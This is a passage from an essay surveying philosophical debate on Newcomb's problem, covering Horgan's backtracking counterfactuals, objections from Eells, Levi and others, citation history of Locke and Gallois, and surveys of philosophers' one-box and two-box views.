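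Lewis explained such conditionals through possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have been. "If *A* were so, *C* would be so" is true if *C* holds in the worlds most similar to ours in which *A* holds. Similarity is vague, and Lewis thought it normally means keeping the past the same for as long as possible. Terence Horgan argued in 1981 that Newcomb's problem requires a different standard, on which the most similar worlds are those where the Predictor is still right. By that standard, someone who takes one box and gets the million would have found the opaque box empty if he had taken both.

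With only the reading of "if" changed, Gibbard and Harper's formula gives $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing when the Chooser is certain that the Predictor is right. Dorst concludes that people who like Gibbard and Harper's approach must either accept a theory much closer to evidential decision theory than it looks, or stop defining causal decision theory by such conditionals.

To justify preferring his reading, Horgan argued that the Chooser is practically certain that the actual world is one where the Predictor is right, so worlds where the Predictor is wrong should not matter to the decision. Ellery Eells accused him of assuming what he was trying to prove, because this certainty had to be "independent" of the choice, which seemed to presuppose backtracking. Horgan answered that he meant only independent of the Chooser's *beliefs* about what he will choose. The Chooser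 can be confident that the prediction will match his act before he has any idea which act it will be.

That answers the charge of circularity, but the argument still has a gap. Being certain that the Predictor *is* right doesn't settle whether he *would* have been right had the Chooser done something else. Similarly, someone can be certain that a barometer agrees with the weather and also know that pushing its needle to "fair" would make it wrong without stopping the rain.

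An infallible Predictor changes this. According to *Two-boxing is irrational*, Gibbard and Harper call a predictor "infallible" if it in fact always predicts correctly, whereas Craig means one that cannot be wrong in any possible world. In Craig's sense, there is no world where the Chooser takes both boxes and finds the million, so he gets his one-box answer without backtracking as a special rule. Gibbard and Harper's definition of causal independence would also fail, since the million would be there if the Chooser took one box but not if the Chooser took both.

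John Martin Fischer tried to separate backtracking from the choice of boxes by claiming that a two-boxer can grant the backtracking conditionals and still rely on dominance. Carlson (1998) argues in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem* that this argument fails.

### Changing the columns

Craig thinks Horgan's case becomes compelling with a payoff table that he takes from John Ferejohn. Its columns describe whether the Predictor is right, and not what he predicted:

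| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Chooser takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act is better both in the column where the Predictor is right and in the column where he is wrong, so the dominance argument doesn't apply. The expected-utility argument favours taking one box if the Predictor is accurate. But the choice can affect which column the Chooser is in. If the million is already in the box, the Predictor was right if the Chooser takes one box and wrong if he takes both. A two-boxer who wants columns that the choice doesn't influence therefore has no reason to accept this table.

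### Levi's objection and Horgan's stalemate

Isaac Levi, whom other philosophers called a "no-boxer", thought that neither side had enough information. He accused Horgan of confusing the two probabilities that "right 90% of the time" can mean. Levi agreed that one should take one box if, given either choice, the Predictor very probably expected it, but the problem as usually stated does not specify this.

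Horgan conceded the logical point and stipulated the missing facts: nearly all past one-boxers got the million, nearly all past two-boxers got $1,000, and the Chooser knows this. Richmond Campbell objected that a problem with so much stipulated can no longer test anyone's principle of choice. That seems too pessimistic, since Gibbard and Harper can accept all of Horgan's facts and still take both boxes. Maitzen and Wilson later went further than Levi, arguing that a regress prevents anyone from understanding the problem.

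By 1985, Horgan himself was calling the debate a "hopeless stalemate". He had asked two-boxers to defend their reading of the conditionals without using conditionals, but came to think they could consistently refuse and treat holding the past fixed as a basic requirement. Craig says Horgan gave up too easily, because the reading of the conditionals is what is in dispute.

The stalemate extends to what the Chooser is free to do. In essays that thiagovscoelho quotes, Horgan's one-boxer says he has the power to take either one box or both, but not the power to falsify the prediction. This claim is more careful than Locke's on page 21, since it leaves both acts open and rules out only a mismatch between the act and the prediction. Horgan's two-boxer answers that if the million is there, he has the power to take it along with the $1,000. They disagree about the Chooser's powers for the same reason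 that they disagree about what would happen if he chose differently.

Horgan tried to make the one-boxer's view vivid with the example of a hungry prisoner who is due to die tomorrow. One box holds a delicious meal. If the Predictor expected him to take only the other box, that box holds a note that will free him. Otherwise it is empty. The prisoner is certain that the prediction is correct. Horgan suspected that most two-boxers would "swallow hard and choose one box". They might, but high stakes can't be what makes one-boxing reasonable, because the son in Nozick's example also has his life at stake, and playing baseball to avoid a genetic disease still looks silly.

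In a later essay, Horgan called the problem a "deep antinomy of practical reason", in which two genuine norms of rationality conflict. He would still take one box. He expected to regret either choice, but he would rather regret passing up the $1,000 than regret being the kind of person for whom the Predictor leaves the box empty.

### Who cited Locke and Gallois

The exchange in *Analysis* had little influence on any of this. PhilArchive lists five works that cite Locke's 1978 paper: two by Craig on divine foreknowledge, Jan Faye's entry on backward causation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weber's game-theoretic paper, and a 2021 article by Zhanglyu Li and Frank Zenker arguing that Newcomb's problem isn't a choice dilemma. The only easy-to-find citations of Gallois are Craig's footnote and Faye's entry.

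Faye's entry, revised in October 2025, is more informative about Gallois. Faye counts the exchange among the earliest discussions of what Newcomb's problem implies for backward causation and free will, and reports that Gallois thought Locke's arguments for taking both boxes were misconceived. This does not settle whether Gallois himself would take one box or both.

The bibliography of *Newcomb's Problem* (Ahmed 2018), a volume of essays by decision theorists, includes Gibbard and Harper, Horgan, Levi and Mackie, but omits Locke, Gallois, and Bar-Hillel and Margalit. A likely reason is that Gibbard and Harper offered a method for making any decision, which later writers could apply and criticise.

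### Recent work and surveys

Determinism has since returned as a problem for that method. Adam Elga argues that no way of supposing an act can both give the intuitively right answer in a bet about the laws of nature and recommend two boxes when the payoffs depend on those same laws. Fusco examines this challenge, which is related to the red and blue cards. In a 2019 paper, Arif Ahmed attacks the two-boxers' excuse that they are poorer only because they never had the opportunity to get the million. He compares them with the agent in a Frankfurt case, who acts on his own, although someone would have forced him to do the same thing if he had wavered. Ahmed argues that anyone who thinks this agent lacks opportunities, as advocates of such cases typically do, can't use the two-boxers' excuse. Lewis was more troubled by choices made with foreknowledge caused by the future events themselves than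 by Newcomb's problem, but *Decision and foreknowledge* concludes that such choices pose no new threat to a suitable version of causal decision theory.

Philosophers lean towards two boxes, unlike Gardner's readers. Creature and Creator's *Newcomb's Problem* reports that in David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2014 study of philosophers' views, 292 favoured two boxes and 198 favoured one, or about 60% to 40% among those who picked a side. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, according to the wiki article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% favoured two boxes and 31.2% favoured one, or about 56% to 44%. The earlier study also found weak correlations between theism and taking one box, and between thinking the mind is physical and taking two.
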